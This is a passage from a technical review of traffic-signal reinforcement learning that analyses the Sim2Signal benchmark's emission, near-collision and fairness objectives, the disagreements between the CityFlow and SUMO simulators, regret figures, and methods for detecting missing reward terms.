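Krajzewicz and colleagues did not validate against measured emissions. They considered this hardly possible because no real-world data existed for a complete vehicle population. They were still working on comparisons with a single Euro 4 car and with PHEM, a more detailed model that calculates emissions from engine power. Agreement with PHEM would be weak evidence of accuracy, because PHEM supplies the basic emission factors for HBEFA 3, the source of SUMO's default emission model.

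*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for fuel-saving driving, also uses SUMO but estimates emissions differently, with neural networks that imitate MOVES, the US Environmental Protection Agency's emission model. It also varies the age and fuel of the vehicles, the road gradient, and the air temperature and humidity. Two groups that both report carbon dioxide from SUMO may therefore be measuring different things.

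CityFlow has no emission model. Its developers built it to train signal controllers quickly and included what that training normally requires. But like SUMO, it simulates each vehicle separately and calculates its speed and acceleration, which an emission model can use as inputs. SUMO also comes with a tool that computes emissions from vehicle movements recorded in other simulators. A team willing to extend CityFlow could therefore estimate carbon dioxide emissions, though the estimate would be only as accurate as CityFlow's accelerations.

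### Near-collisions

A city judges road safety mainly by crashes. Since SUMO's traffic has none, Al Rafi and colleagues use a surrogate safety measure, which counts dangerous situations instead. Their measure uses the time to collision, or TTC, which is how long it would take a car to hit the car ahead if both kept their present speeds:

TTC = d / (v_f − v_l)

Here d is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, v_f is the follower's speed and v_l is the leader's. If the gap is 9 metres and the follower is closing at 8 metres per second, the time to collision is 9/8, or 1.125 seconds. This counts as a conflict because it is below the benchmark's threshold of 1.5 seconds. With a gap of 15 metres and the same closing speed, the time to collision would be 1.875 seconds, which would not count as a conflict.

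The formula applies only while the follower is faster than the leader. A car following one metre behind another at the same speed has no defined time to collision, so it isn't counted as a near-collision, although its driver would have almost no time to react if the leader braked.

The threshold can also count fairly normal braking as a conflict. In the 9-metre example, the follower can match the leader's speed in time by braking at about 3.6 metres per second squared, less than the 4.5 that the benchmark's cars can reach without emergency braking. A driver who brakes at 4.5 from top speed and stops just behind a standing queue has a time to collision of 1.49 seconds at the start and less after that. SUMO's drivers try to stay at least one second behind the car ahead, so many will brake earlier, but the number of conflicts probably still depends a good deal on how many cars have to join the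 back of a queue.

Al Rafi and colleagues count each vehicle as at most one conflict per episode, so a car whose time to collision falls once to 1.4 seconds counts as much as one that reaches 0.3 seconds at several junctions. The rule stops one long encounter from adding a conflict at every time step, but it also caps the count at the number of vehicles, which is about 2,000 in an hour at the single Cologne junction. Once most vehicles have had a conflict, the count can barely rise further, even under a more dangerous policy. *IntersectionZoo* mentions an alternative, the minimum time to collision across all vehicles, which reflects severity but can depend on a single driver.

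The count covers only rear-end conflicts, in which a car closes on the one ahead. SUMO's built-in device for recording safety measures stores every open encounter and runs out of memory in long, congested episodes, so Al Rafi and colleagues instead look up each car's leader at every step. They argue that rear-end conflicts are the kind that signal control induces. This is reasonable for drivers who brake at a changing light, but signals are also meant to keep crossing streams of traffic apart. The count omits conflicts that occur when a driver turns across oncoming traffic or squeezes in where two streams merge. It also omits near misses with pedestrians, because the benchmark simulates only vehicles.

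The conflict count is useful to a city only if it helps predict crashes. Al Rafi and colleagues take the measure and its threshold from a 2017 review of surrogate indicators by Mahmud and colleagues, and do not compare conflicts with recorded crashes. SUMO cannot provide that comparison because it has no crashes. Researchers would have to record conflicts and crashes at real junctions for long enough to observe a useful number of crashes, preferably before and after a change in signal timing. A correlation across junctions would not be enough, because busy junctions are likely to have more of both regardless of signal timing.

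The simulated drivers may also follow one another at unrealistic distances, which directly affect the time to collision. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of CityFlow and SUMO, uses six driver types from earlier research, ranging from aggressive to courteous, with minimum gaps to the car ahead of 1.2 to 2.5 metres. In Sim2Signal's nominal setting the minimum gap is 0.5 metres, smaller than for the most aggressive of these types. Al Rafi and colleagues calibrated their vehicle parameters so that the two simulators agreed on travel time and throughput, but this doesn't test whether the following distances are realistic.

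CityFlow's drivers also keep a safe distance from the car ahead, so the simulator already tracks the gaps and speeds that the formula needs. As with emissions, it does not calculate a penalty from them.

### Fairness

A controller is unfair, as Al Rafi and colleagues define it, when it keeps giving green to one approach (a road leading into the junction) while vehicles wait on another. Let Cᵢ(t) be the number of vehicles that have left approach i between the start of the episode and time t. The fairness cost is

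φ_fair(t) = max |Cᵢ(t) − Cⱼ(t)|

where the maximum covers every pair of approaches that both have vehicles waiting at time t. If fewer than two approaches have vehicles waiting, the cost is zero.

Suppose 300 vehicles have left the main road and 40 have left the side street, with cars waiting on both. The fairness cost is 260. The cost drops to zero if the side street's queue clears, and returns to roughly 260 when the next car arrives there.

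Calculating fairness requires only the number of vehicles that have left each approach and whether any are waiting. CityFlow can provide both, so fairness is a visible component, and the main text of Sim2Signal wrongly groups it with the components that exist only in the deployment environment.

The simulators can count vehicles exactly, but the formula may not capture what people mean by fairness. It gives every approach equal weight regardless of its traffic. In the example, the main road may have had seven or eight times as many cars, and drivers on both roads may have waited equally long, but the formula still gives 260. To lower that figure, the controller must either hold back the main road or clear one of the queues completely. A city that cares about equal waiting times would need a different measure. Al Rafi and colleagues also had to adjust the objective because a gridlocked junction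 could score well on fairness.

### Where CityFlow and SUMO disagree

Even with agreed formulas for emissions, near-collisions and fairness, the results depend on how the simulator moves its cars. Chen, Carley and colleagues ran CityFlow and SUMO with the same routes and fixed-time signal program. They varied the rule drivers use to follow the car ahead, how aggressive the drivers are, and the gaps they accept when changing lanes. In each of two experiments, they ran 300 combinations of these settings and road networks, nine times each.

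The simulators differed by a statistically significant amount in every quantity the researchers compared: travel time, waiting time, the numbers of moving and queued vehicles in each lane, and the speed and acceleration of individual vehicles. This is a weak finding because the main measure of disagreement, the root mean squared error, is positive whenever the two simulators differ at all, even trivially.

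With the baseline driver settings, the error in travel time was about twice as large on a congested grid of streets as on an uncongested grid with a similar layout, but the errors in speed and acceleration were larger on the uncongested grid. Better agreement on travel time can therefore come with worse agreement on speed and acceleration. This is a particular concern for anyone who wants to calculate emissions from CityFlow's vehicle movements, because SUMO's emission formula uses speed and acceleration as inputs.

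The researchers also put SUMO's version of the default car-following rule into CityFlow, but this generally made no significant difference. They suggest several other possible causes, including how each simulator handles signals, the order in which it updates vehicles, and randomness, which SUMO uses much more than CityFlow.

In another comparison, Al Rafi and colleagues (Sim2Signal) ran a fixed-time controller in both simulators. The controller gives each phase 30 seconds in a set order, regardless of traffic. The table shows the average travel times on four of the road networks. The CityFlow times are calculated from the differences they report.

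| Road network | CityFlow | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, one junction | 552 s | 277 s |
| Bullhead City, three junctions | 335 s | 194 s |
| Tempe, one junction | 192 s | 198 s |
| Cologne, three junctions | 101 s | 169 s |

A trip through the Hangzhou junction took twice as long in CityFlow as in SUMO, but trips in Cologne were much faster in CityFlow. Al Rafi and colleagues did not calibrate these runs, and they attribute the large negative differences to disagreement between the simulators under congestion. For one of the learned controllers they calibrated, the difference at the Hangzhou junction was only 0.3 seconds. That agreement applies to the policy they checked, and a retrained policy that leads to longer queues might behave quite differently in the two simulators.

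Delay is a visible component, but Al Rafi and colleagues report it only as measured in SUMO because they do not consider the two simulators' delay figures comparable. A visible component can therefore also change meaning after deployment, even if its name and weight stay the same.

SUMO is the more detailed simulator, but it also needs validation. Chen, Carley and colleagues cite a study that compared SUMO's simulated traffic in Ingolstadt with vehicle counts and crossing times from road detectors. CityFlow's developers validated their simulator by comparing its average travel times with SUMO's. Neither comparison tested emissions or near-collisions. Chen, Carley and colleagues write that engineers use simulators because detailed real-world data are hard to collect, but they need such data to validate the simulators.

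Measurement errors affect regret only if they differ between policies. If SUMO overstated every policy's emissions by the same number of kilograms, the error would cancel when one score is subtracted from another. An inflated figure for idling does not cancel, because it adds more to the emissions of policies with longer waits. This causes no inconsistency within Sim2Signal, because Sim2Signal defines the deployment objective by what SUMO computes. In a real city, the same regret figure would combine the loss from training on the wrong objective with the errors of the emission and conflict models.

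## What a benchmark with a hidden objective found

Sim2Signal measures the regret of twenty controllers that were trained in CityFlow and then run in SUMO without correction. Each was scored on four objectives not used in its training, and in 79 of the 80 cases the controller did worse than one trained in SUMO on the objective itself. Al Rafi and colleagues also publish enough detail to estimate how much of this loss comes from the terms CityFlow cannot compute. By this estimate, those terms cause almost none of the loss for carbon dioxide, while their share of the loss for near-collisions depends on the junction.

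### The experiment

The benchmark includes two road networks from each of five cities (Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou), one with a single junction and one with 3 to 16 junctions. The researchers trained two kinds of controller on every network. DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate the return that would follow each possible phase, and picks the phase with the highest estimate. PressLight learns in a similar way but is trained to reduce pressure, the difference between the queues on the lanes leading into a junction and those on the lanes leading out.

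Training produced many versions of the policy. The researchers deployed one that performed about equally well in CityFlow and SUMO, so that differences between the simulators would not distort the benchmark's tests of faulty sensors and delayed signals. The deployed version may therefore not be the best one.

The four deployment objectives use these weights, where a blank means zero:

| Objective | Queue | Delay | Waiting | Carbon dioxide | Fairness | Near-collisions |
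|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | | | |
| Emission | 0.5 | | | 2.0 | | |
| Fairness | 0.5 | | 1.0 | | 2.0 | |
| Safety | 0.5 | | | | | 2.0 |

Only the emission and safety objectives contain an unmeasured term.

The benchmark hides these weights from anyone trying to correct a controller. After an hour of simulated traffic in SUMO, a designer would see a single score, such as −1.102, without knowing how much of it came from queues and how much from carbon dioxide. The benchmark's three correction methods must rely on such scores. Direct transfer does not use them, so on each network the same policy is scored under all four objectives. With PressLight's policy, traffic at the single Tempe junction emits 603.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide in an hour under every objective, and only the weights used to calculate the score differ.

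The researchers trained a separate reward oracle for each network, objective and type of controller. Each oracle trained for 200 episodes in SUMO, with the full deployment objective as its reward at every step. A correction method may use at most 100 SUMO episodes and never trains its policy on that reward. The researchers tested each oracle repeatedly during training and reported its best score on the deployment objective.

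### What direct transfer lost

The table gives results for four of the ten networks. The first number in each cell is direct transfer's score and the second is the oracle's. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Network and controller | Efficiency | Emission | Fairness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe 1×1, PressLight | −0.764 / −0.335 | −1.102 / −0.999 | −6.885 / −2.747 | −0.173 / −0.120 |
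| Tempe 1×1, DQN | −0.490 / −0.342 | −1.024 / −0.997 | −6.223 / −2.898 | −0.160 / −0.119 |
| Bullhead 1, PressLight | −0.776 / −0.353 | −1.121 / −0.965 | −10.098 / −0.671 | −0.117 / −0.048 |
| Bullhead 1, DQN | −0.722 / −0.349 | −1.082 / −0.964 | −9.056 / −0.632 | −0.120 / −0.046 |
| Hangzhou 1×1, PressLight | −2.696 / −1.056 | −2.463 / −1.757 | −7.550 / −5.415 | −0.910 / −0.825 |
| Hangzhou 1×1, DQN | −2.473 / −0.992 | −2.287 / −1.799 | −7.144 / −5.157 | −0.904 / −0.839 |
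| Cologne 3, PressLight | −0.792 / −0.778 | −0.931 / −0.894 | −1.540 / −1.557 | −0.357 / −0.236 |
| Cologne 3, DQN | −0.829 / −0.771 | −0.930 / −0.897 | −1.538 / −1.524 | −0.314 / −0.210 |

At the Tempe junction, PressLight's regret on the emission objective is 1.102 − 0.999, or 0.103. At the single Bullhead City junction, its regret on the fairness objective is 9.427. The ratio of about ninety between these regrets doesn't measure how much worse the second policy is, because the score depends on the network and the objective. The score adds up the costs of all the junctions in a network, using the same normalizing constants everywhere, so it grows with the size of the network and the amount of traffic. The emission oracle for the 16 junctions in Tempe scores −12.171, mostly because there are more junctions and more cars. The four objectives also aren't on a common scale, since a typical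 fairness cost is several times a typical near-collision cost.

A rough way around this is to divide the regret by the cost of direct transfer, which gives the share of that cost the oracle avoids. The result for the Tempe example is 9 per cent and for the Bullhead City example 93 per cent. The medians over the ten networks, calculated from the published scores, are:

| Objective | Does it contain an unmeasured term? | PressLight | DQN |
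|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | No | 40% | 29% |
| Emission | Yes | 12% | 6% |
| Fairness | No | 56% | 52% |
| Safety | Yes | 56% | 48% |

The emission objective has the smallest regret as a share of cost, well below the efficiency objective. If unmeasured terms were the main cause of regret, the emission and safety objectives should have the largest shares. The emission share is small partly because cars emit carbon dioxide whenever they drive, and no signal timing can avoid most of that. These emissions raise the cost by which the regret is divided. This does not explain the efficiency objective's large regret, however.

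Despite their regret, these policies scored better under direct transfer than a controller with fixed 30-second phases in 79 of the 80 comparisons. The exception was PressLight's fairness score on the three-junction network in Bullhead City. The fixed-time controller is a weak baseline, though, because a city would normally have tuned its signals better.

### Why regret is positive when nothing is missing

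Regret on the efficiency objective, the benchmark's sanity check, is positive on all ten networks for both controllers. It would be close to zero if regret measured only the effect of missing components. At the single Hangzhou junction, the oracle avoids about 60 per cent of the cost.

The oracle differs from the direct-transfer policy in at least four ways unrelated to missing terms. It learned in SUMO, so it could adapt to how SUMO's cars accelerate, queue and change lanes. It trained on the exact weights of the efficiency objective, while PressLight trained on pressure and DQN on its own usual reward. The researchers kept the version of the oracle with the best deployment score, but chose the direct-transfer policy for agreement between the simulators. SUMO also repeats the same hour of traffic exactly, so the oracle may have learned the peculiarities of that hour, an advantage that could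 disappear with different traffic.

The emission, fairness and safety oracles have these advantages too, so their regret figures combine the cost of the missing term with everything else. The efficiency oracle offers a way to separate the two, because it learned in SUMO but had no unmeasured term in its reward. If every score R is on the deployment objective of interest, then

regret = [R(oracle) − R(efficiency oracle)] + [R(efficiency oracle) − R(direct transfer)]

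The first bracket is roughly how much worse a policy does when the term is left out and everything else is favourable. The second is how much a policy gains by learning in SUMO on the visible terms alone. The two effects are not perfectly separated, because the efficiency objective also weights delay and waiting, which the emission and safety objectives leave out.

### Carbon dioxide: almost nothing to gain from the missing term

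Al Rafi and colleagues' results can be used to compare their efficiency and emission oracles, although they do not make this comparison. The table shows how many kilograms of carbon dioxide vehicles emitted in one simulated hour under PressLight controllers on nine of the ten networks.

| Network | Direct transfer | Efficiency oracle | Emission oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe 1×1 | 603.1 | 569.6 | 573.0 |
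| Bullhead 1 | 377.8 | 364.7 | 362.8 |
| Cologne 1 | 222.5 | 194.8 | 199.5 |
| Ingolstadt 1 | 82.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| Hangzhou 1×1 | 425.7 | 343.2 | 340.3 |
| Tempe 16 | 4,052.4 | 3,587.5 | 3,601.3 |
| Bullhead 3 | 1,243.1 | 1,171.3 | 1,172.8 |
| Cologne 3 | 181.0 | 178.2 | 177.6 |
| Ingolstadt 7 | 189.3 | 169.5 | 171.8 |

Direct transfer emits between 2 and 25 per cent more than the emission oracle. The efficiency oracle, which received no information about emissions, emits at most 2.4 per cent less than the emission oracle on five of the nine networks and at most 0.9 per cent more on the others.

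The DQN oracles give much the same result. Emissions are lower under the efficiency oracle than under the emission oracle on seven of the nine networks, by up to 3.4 per cent at the single Hangzhou junction. On the other two networks, they are at most 1.1 per cent higher.

In all twelve cases where the efficiency oracle emits less, its average queue is also as short as the emission oracle's or shorter. The emission objective counts only queues and carbon dioxide, so the efficiency oracle should score better on it if the published totals rise and fall with the emissions used in the score. The emission oracle is therefore probably not the best available policy for its own objective in most of these comparisons. Two hundred episodes may be too few to find the small improvements that the extra term makes worthwhile.

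The scores show the same pattern on the tenth network, Hangzhou 4×4, which has 16 junctions. MaxPressure, a fixed rule that uses only queues and always gives green to the phase with the greatest pressure, scores −6.914 on the emission objective. That is within 0.3 per cent of the −6.896 scored by the better of the two emission oracles, which was trained on carbon dioxide.

This is probably because emissions in SUMO depend mainly on how long cars spend on the road, so a policy that shortens trips also achieves most of the emission objective. At the single Hangzhou junction, the average trip takes 22 per cent less time under PressLight's emission oracle than under direct transfer, and emissions are 20 per cent lower.

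The missing carbon dioxide term therefore contributes little to the regret on the emission objective, and most of the loss comes from the other differences between direct transfer and the oracle. This conclusion depends on the emission model as well as the traffic. If the model assigned lower emissions to gentler acceleration, an emission oracle might achieve reductions that an efficiency oracle would not. The result might also differ in a city with many heavy lorries, whose stops add a lot of emissions.

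### Near-collisions: a real conflict at some junctions

At the single Tempe junction, the results for near-collisions are quite different from those for carbon dioxide. With PressLight, there are 259 near-collisions in the hour under direct transfer, 404 under the efficiency oracle and 173 under the safety oracle. The DQN figures are similar, at 255, 383 and 178. Compared with direct transfer, learning in SUMO on the visible objectives shortens the queues but makes near-collisions about 50 per cent more frequent.

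The published results allow a rough estimate of how this would affect the safety score. The safety scores at this junction match, to within 0.002, a penalty of about 0.0025 for each vehicle in the average queue plus 0.00056 for each near-collision. With an average queue of 5.1 vehicles and 404 near-collisions, PressLight's efficiency oracle would score about −0.24, compared with −0.173 for direct transfer and −0.120 for the safety oracle.

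The two bracketed terms in the regret formula then have opposite signs. Leaving out near-collisions adds about 0.12 to the regret, while learning in SUMO on the visible costs subtracts about 0.07. The reported total is 0.053, less than half of what the omission alone adds. The direct-transfer policy does better on safety than the efficiency oracle only because it is worse at shortening queues. An engineer who made the simulator's traffic more realistic without adding near-collisions to the reward could therefore make this junction more dangerous.

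Here the unmeasured term H rises as the visible cost V falls. This also happens at the single Bullhead City junction, where near-collisions under PressLight rise from 160 with direct transfer to 209 with the efficiency oracle. The safety oracle reduces them to 64. But at the single Cologne junction, the efficiency oracle reduces near-collisions from 1,292 to about 1,100, and on the 16-junction Tempe network it reduces them from 6,938 to about 4,200, probably because drivers join the back of a queue less often.

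A designer who knew only that CityFlow leaves out near-collisions could not tell which of these junctions would have the problem. Tempe 1×1 and Tempe 16 are in the same city and use the same two simulators and objective, but the unmeasured term moves in opposite directions.

The low conflict counts of some safety oracles also need careful interpretation, because a few of these policies let through only about half the usual traffic. The Tempe and Bullhead City oracles serve about as many vehicles as direct transfer does, so they do not have this problem.

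### Fairness: an omission that sometimes doesn't matter

Fairness is a visible component that both controllers happened to leave out, so the fairness results are not direct evidence about unmeasured terms. They do show how misleading a large regret can be. At the single Bullhead City junction, DQN's fairness oracle avoids 93 per cent of the penalty from direct transfer, which makes it look as though the controller clearly needed fairness in its reward.

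But the efficiency oracle at the same junction behaves almost identically to the fairness oracle. Both have an average trip of 122.2 seconds and an average queue of 1.8 vehicles, and their carbon dioxide totals differ by 0.1 kilograms. A controller that clears its queues quickly rarely has vehicles waiting on two approaches at once, so its fairness cost is often zero whether or not its reward includes fairness.

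At the single Tempe junction, the controller does have to give up a good deal of efficiency to do well on the fairness objective. DQN's fairness oracle has an average queue of 15.3 vehicles, about three times as long as the efficiency oracle's 5.2, and its average trip takes 167.5 seconds instead of 148.1.

The published figures don't allow a direct comparison of fairness. At the Tempe junction, the number of vehicles served differs between approaches by 323 under the fairness oracle and 309 under direct transfer, although the oracle's fairness score is less than half as bad. The vehicle figures look like readings from a single moment, probably the end of the hour, while the score reflects the whole hour.

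### When other policies beat the oracle

On the three-junction Cologne network, PressLight's direct-transfer policy scores −1.540 on fairness and its oracle scores −1.557, so the regret is negative, at −0.017. Regret is positive in all 40 DQN results, but this result contradicts Al Rafi and colleagues' statement that it is positive on every network and setting. The DQN oracle for the same network and objective scores slightly higher, at −1.524, and PressLight's regret measured against it would be positive, at 0.016.

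The safety oracles for Hangzhou are weaker. At the single junction, all three correction methods produced DQN policies that beat the oracle's −0.839, the best scoring −0.792, even though these policies were trained in CityFlow. One PressLight policy scored −0.795 against its oracle's −0.825. On the 16-junction network, MaxPressure, a rule that needs no training, scored −0.877 on safety. This was better than the DQN oracle (−0.948) and the PressLight oracle (−1.005), which had both been trained on the objective for 200 hours of simulated traffic.

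In such cases the reported regret is too small. DQN's direct-transfer policy at the single Hangzhou junction has a safety regret of 0.065 relative to the oracle, but 0.112 relative to the best policy found. For PressLight on the 16-junction network, measuring against MaxPressure instead of the oracle raises the safety regret from 0.195 to 0.323.

Comparing the two types of controller gives a partial check on the other oracles. On the emission objective, the DQN and PressLight oracles agree to within 2.5 per cent on every network, although they learned separately. They would be unlikely to stop at such similar scores if far better policies were easy to find. They agree less closely on fairness, where the difference reaches about 14 per cent on the seven-junction Ingolstadt network.

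### One seed and no real street

Every result comes from a single training run with seed 0, the number that fixes the random choices during training. The benchmark's other tests report an average and spread over five versions of each policy, but this spread only shows how much versions from the same run differ. The reward results have no measure of spread. Running the same policy again in SUMO gives exactly the same score, but training it again would give a somewhat different policy. This can happen even with the same seed because CityFlow splits its work across several processor threads.

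Large regrets, such as those for fairness in Bullhead City, probably do not depend on the seed, because they appear with both controllers and are many times larger than the difference between the two oracles. Small regrets are less certain. For example, DQN's emission regret at the single Ingolstadt junction is 0.002, less than the 0.004 difference between the DQN and PressLight oracles there. The small differences in carbon dioxide between the efficiency and emission oracles may also reverse with another seed. It is more certain that these differences are small on nine networks and with two controllers.

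Two more sets of training runs would separate the causes of regret better than the existing oracles can. Training each controller in CityFlow on the efficiency objective's exact weights would remove the effect of its usual reward. Training each controller in SUMO on its usual reward would remove the effect of the simulator. Repeating both with several seeds would show whether the remaining differences are larger than chance alone would produce.

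None of this establishes what would happen on a real street. *Reproducible and Low-cost Sim-to-Real Environment for Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical test site that is a possible intermediate step. It is a scale model of a real road layout, about 4.3 metres on each side, with cameras, actual signal controllers and an indoor positioning system that tracks the vehicles. Researchers could use such a site to measure how close the model cars come to one another instead of relying on SUMO's driver model, although the cars would still lack human drivers. The site would be less useful for measuring carbon dioxide, because a full-sized car's exhaust depends on its engine and weight.

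## Detecting a missing or faulty term

A city that cannot train an oracle needs another way to check whether its controller learned the wrong objective. Some tests need only the formula of the training reward, while others need a handful of scores from deployment or a second policy that the city already trusts. The same tests can also reveal faults in the deployment objective, and two of the objectives in Sim2Signal have had such a fault.

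### Checks that need only the reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks that designers can run on a reward function, whatever the learning algorithm. They tried the checks on 19 publications in which reinforcement learning drives a car, and studied ten of these closely. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. The table applies all eight to a traffic signal reward that counts only queues.

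| Check | What the designer looks for | Queue-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of behaving instead of a result | Passes if the city wants short queues for their own sake |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that people and the reward rank differently | Fails |
| Risk tolerance | More risk than people would accept for the same gain | Fails |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that the reward encourages | Unknown before training |
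| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but carry no reward | Warning: emissions, near-collisions, pedestrians |
| Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted twice | Passes |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the policy looks right | Depends on how the designers chose it |
| Incomplete description | No statement of discounting, time step or end of episode | Depends on the documentation |

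Shaping means supplementing a reward for results with hints about how to behave. Thirteen of the 19 driving publications did this, for example by penalizing lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Among traffic signal rewards, PressLight's pressure is more doubtful than queue length as a measure of results. Pressure is zero when the queues leading into a junction are as long as those leading out, whether they are all empty or all full. Low pressure is therefore a means of keeping traffic moving, and drivers have no reason to want it for itself.

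The preference check requires a reward to give outcome A a lower total than outcome B exactly when people consider A worse. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards they studied closely, and seven of those nine failed the check by giving the crash the higher total. The designers could have discovered this by hand before training.

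Two hours at the junction with equal queues but different numbers of near-collisions are enough to make the queue-only reward fail. But anyone who thinks of this pair already knows that the reward omits near-collisions. To find a term that nobody has listed, a city could show residents and traffic officers recordings of hours with equal queue scores and ask which hour they would prefer. This works only if the recordings show the difference. Viewers cannot see carbon dioxide, and a CityFlow replay would show near-collisions only as realistically as CityFlow's simulated drivers behave.

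The risk check compares a certain outcome with a gamble. If A is a crash, B is staying parked and C is a successful trip, the reward is indifferent at the probability of success p for which

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

where G is the total reward of an outcome. With invented totals of −90 for a crash, 0 for staying parked and 10 for a successful trip, p is 0.9. A car with this reward should set out as long as it crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points of the nine driving rewards into kilometres per crash and compared them with accident figures. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest would accept about 2,000 crashes for each one by that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety standards do not apply.) A queue-only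 reward does worse than any of them in one respect, because it accepts any number of near-collisions in return for any reduction in queues.

The warning about missing attributes is the check most relevant to unmeasured terms, and it is little more than a list of attributes. For driving, the list includes progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger comfort, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. A traffic department can go through such a list before choosing a simulator as well as before choosing a reward.

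All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them. Such tuning is a poor safeguard against omitting a term that the simulator cannot measure. For example, designers who tune a traffic signal controller in CityFlow will notice a side street that rarely gets a green light, but not a rise in near-collisions.

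### Distances between reward functions

Designers who have both the training reward and the city's objective in writing can calculate how much they differ without training a policy on either. One measure, equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), first removes any shaping that cannot change which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of traffic states, actions and next states, and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when the rewards are perfectly positively correlated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

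Suppose training rewards only −Q, where Q is the queue cost, and the city's objective is −(0.5Q + 2H), where H is the near-collision cost. If Q and H have equal variance and are uncorrelated in the chosen data, ρ is 0.24 and the distance is 0.62 (leaving aside the correction for shaping). If their correlation is 0.9, ρ rises to 0.94 and the distance falls to 0.18. The formulas are the same in both cases, so the distance depends heavily on the traffic that the designers choose. A small distance on traffic recorded under the old signals therefore doesn't guarantee a small distance under a new controller.

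The calculation needs a value of H for every step, so the designers would have to run it on data from SUMO or the street. More importantly, somebody must have put H into the city's objective. A reward distance can show how serious a known omission is, but it cannot reveal one that nobody has noticed. If everyone has forgotten near-collisions, both formulas omit them and the distance is zero.

### Unexplained differences in deployment scores

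Scores from deployment can reveal a term that nobody has identified, if it affects them. For example, if a city's satisfaction with a controller depends partly on near-collisions, its ratings will vary in ways that queues cannot explain.

The simplest way to look for this is to deploy several policies, fit a line that predicts the city's cost from the visible components, and examine the residuals, the differences between actual and fitted costs. Here is an invented case with four policies, one visible component and a true weight of 1 on queues:

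| Policy | Queue cost in the simulator | City's total cost | Fitted cost | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.58 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | −0.04 |

The fitted line is 0.34 + 0.6 times the queue cost, and it leaves almost two thirds of the variation in the city's cost unexplained. One possible reason is a missing term. If near-collisions have a weight of 2 and normalized values of 0.15, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05, adding the weighted values to the queue costs gives exactly the totals in the table.

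But the same totals can arise when no term is missing. Suppose the city cares only about queues, and real drivers react more slowly than those in CityFlow. The four policies might then produce real queue costs of 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, which would also be the city's total costs because nothing else counts. The residuals would be the same as if a term were missing, although the only fault is in how the simulator models traffic.

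The city can distinguish the two cases by measuring the queues on the street and fitting the line again. If near-collisions are missing from the reward, the street queues match the simulated ones and the residuals don't change. If the real traffic differs from the simulated traffic, the street queues predict the cost perfectly and every residual is zero. At a real junction both faults are likely, so the residuals would shrink but not to zero.

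Even residuals based on street measurements can have other causes. The city's cost may rise more than proportionally with the queue, or its detectors may miscount. Traffic also changes from day to day, so the city would need to run at least one policy several times and compare the residuals with the ordinary variation in its score. The benchmark avoids this problem because SUMO can repeat a run exactly. A fit with five visible components and a constant has six adjustable numbers, so it can match any six policies perfectly unless some of them are redundant. It usually needs at least seven policies before a residual can appear.

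A missing term that closely follows a visible one leaves almost no residual. At the single Tempe junction, Al Rafi and colleagues report travel time and carbon dioxide for ten policies under the emission objective. A linear fit with a slope of about 2.9 kilograms per second of average travel time predicts each policy's total of nearly 600 kilograms to within one kilogram, so a residual test that included travel time would find almost nothing. The omission does little harm as long as this relation holds, but a later policy may break it, and data from ten policies that all behave similarly can't be used to predict when that will happen.

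### Pairs that the two objectives rank in opposite order

Two or three deployed policies are too few to fit a line to their scores, but the order of the scores can still be informative because it doesn't depend on their units or scale. In the invented case, policy 1 ranks above policy 2 and policy 3 above policy 4 on the simulator's scores, but both orders are reversed on the city's scores.

Sim2Signal contains a clear example. Al Rafi and colleagues trained corrected policies in CityFlow for each deployment objective, in addition to the direct-transfer policy. The table shows how three PressLight policies performed on the safety objective at the single Tempe junction.

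| Policy | Average trip | Average queue | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 159.4 s | 11.3 | −0.173 |
| Dynamic reward shaping | 158.4 s | 10.8 | −0.230 |
| Multi-objective RL | 156.5 s | 9.6 | −0.286 |

From the first row to the last, trips and queues get shorter and the safety score gets worse. An engineer who could see only these columns would have good reason to suspect a missing term. If the score were a weighted sum of visible costs, with no negative weights, a policy that did at least as well on every visible cost could not score worse. The engineer would still have to check the other visible costs, such as waiting time. The published counts show that near-collisions in the hour rose from 259 under direct transfer to 365 under the second policy and 467 under the third.

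A difference in dynamics between the simulators cannot explain this reversal, because all the figures come from SUMO. It could if the queues had been measured in CityFlow and the scores in SUMO, since a policy may produce shorter queues in one simulator and longer queues in the other.

A reversal is weaker evidence of a missing term when each policy does better on some measured quantity. At the single Bullhead City junction, the fixed-time controller scores −1.708 on efficiency and the queue-based rule MaxPressure scores −45.633. On safety, MaxPressure does better, scoring −0.398 against −0.713. The safety objective adds near-collisions, but it also drops the efficiency objective's terms for delay and waiting. A few drivers' very long waits could account for MaxPressure's low efficiency score, regardless of near-collisions. The reversal shows only that the two objectives differ, and a wrong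 weight could produce it as easily as a missing term.

Neither test can find a term that the deployment score also leaves out. If the city rates its traffic signals by queues and complaints, and nobody complains about exhaust, carbon dioxide will not appear in any residual or reversal.

### Comparing decisions with a trusted policy

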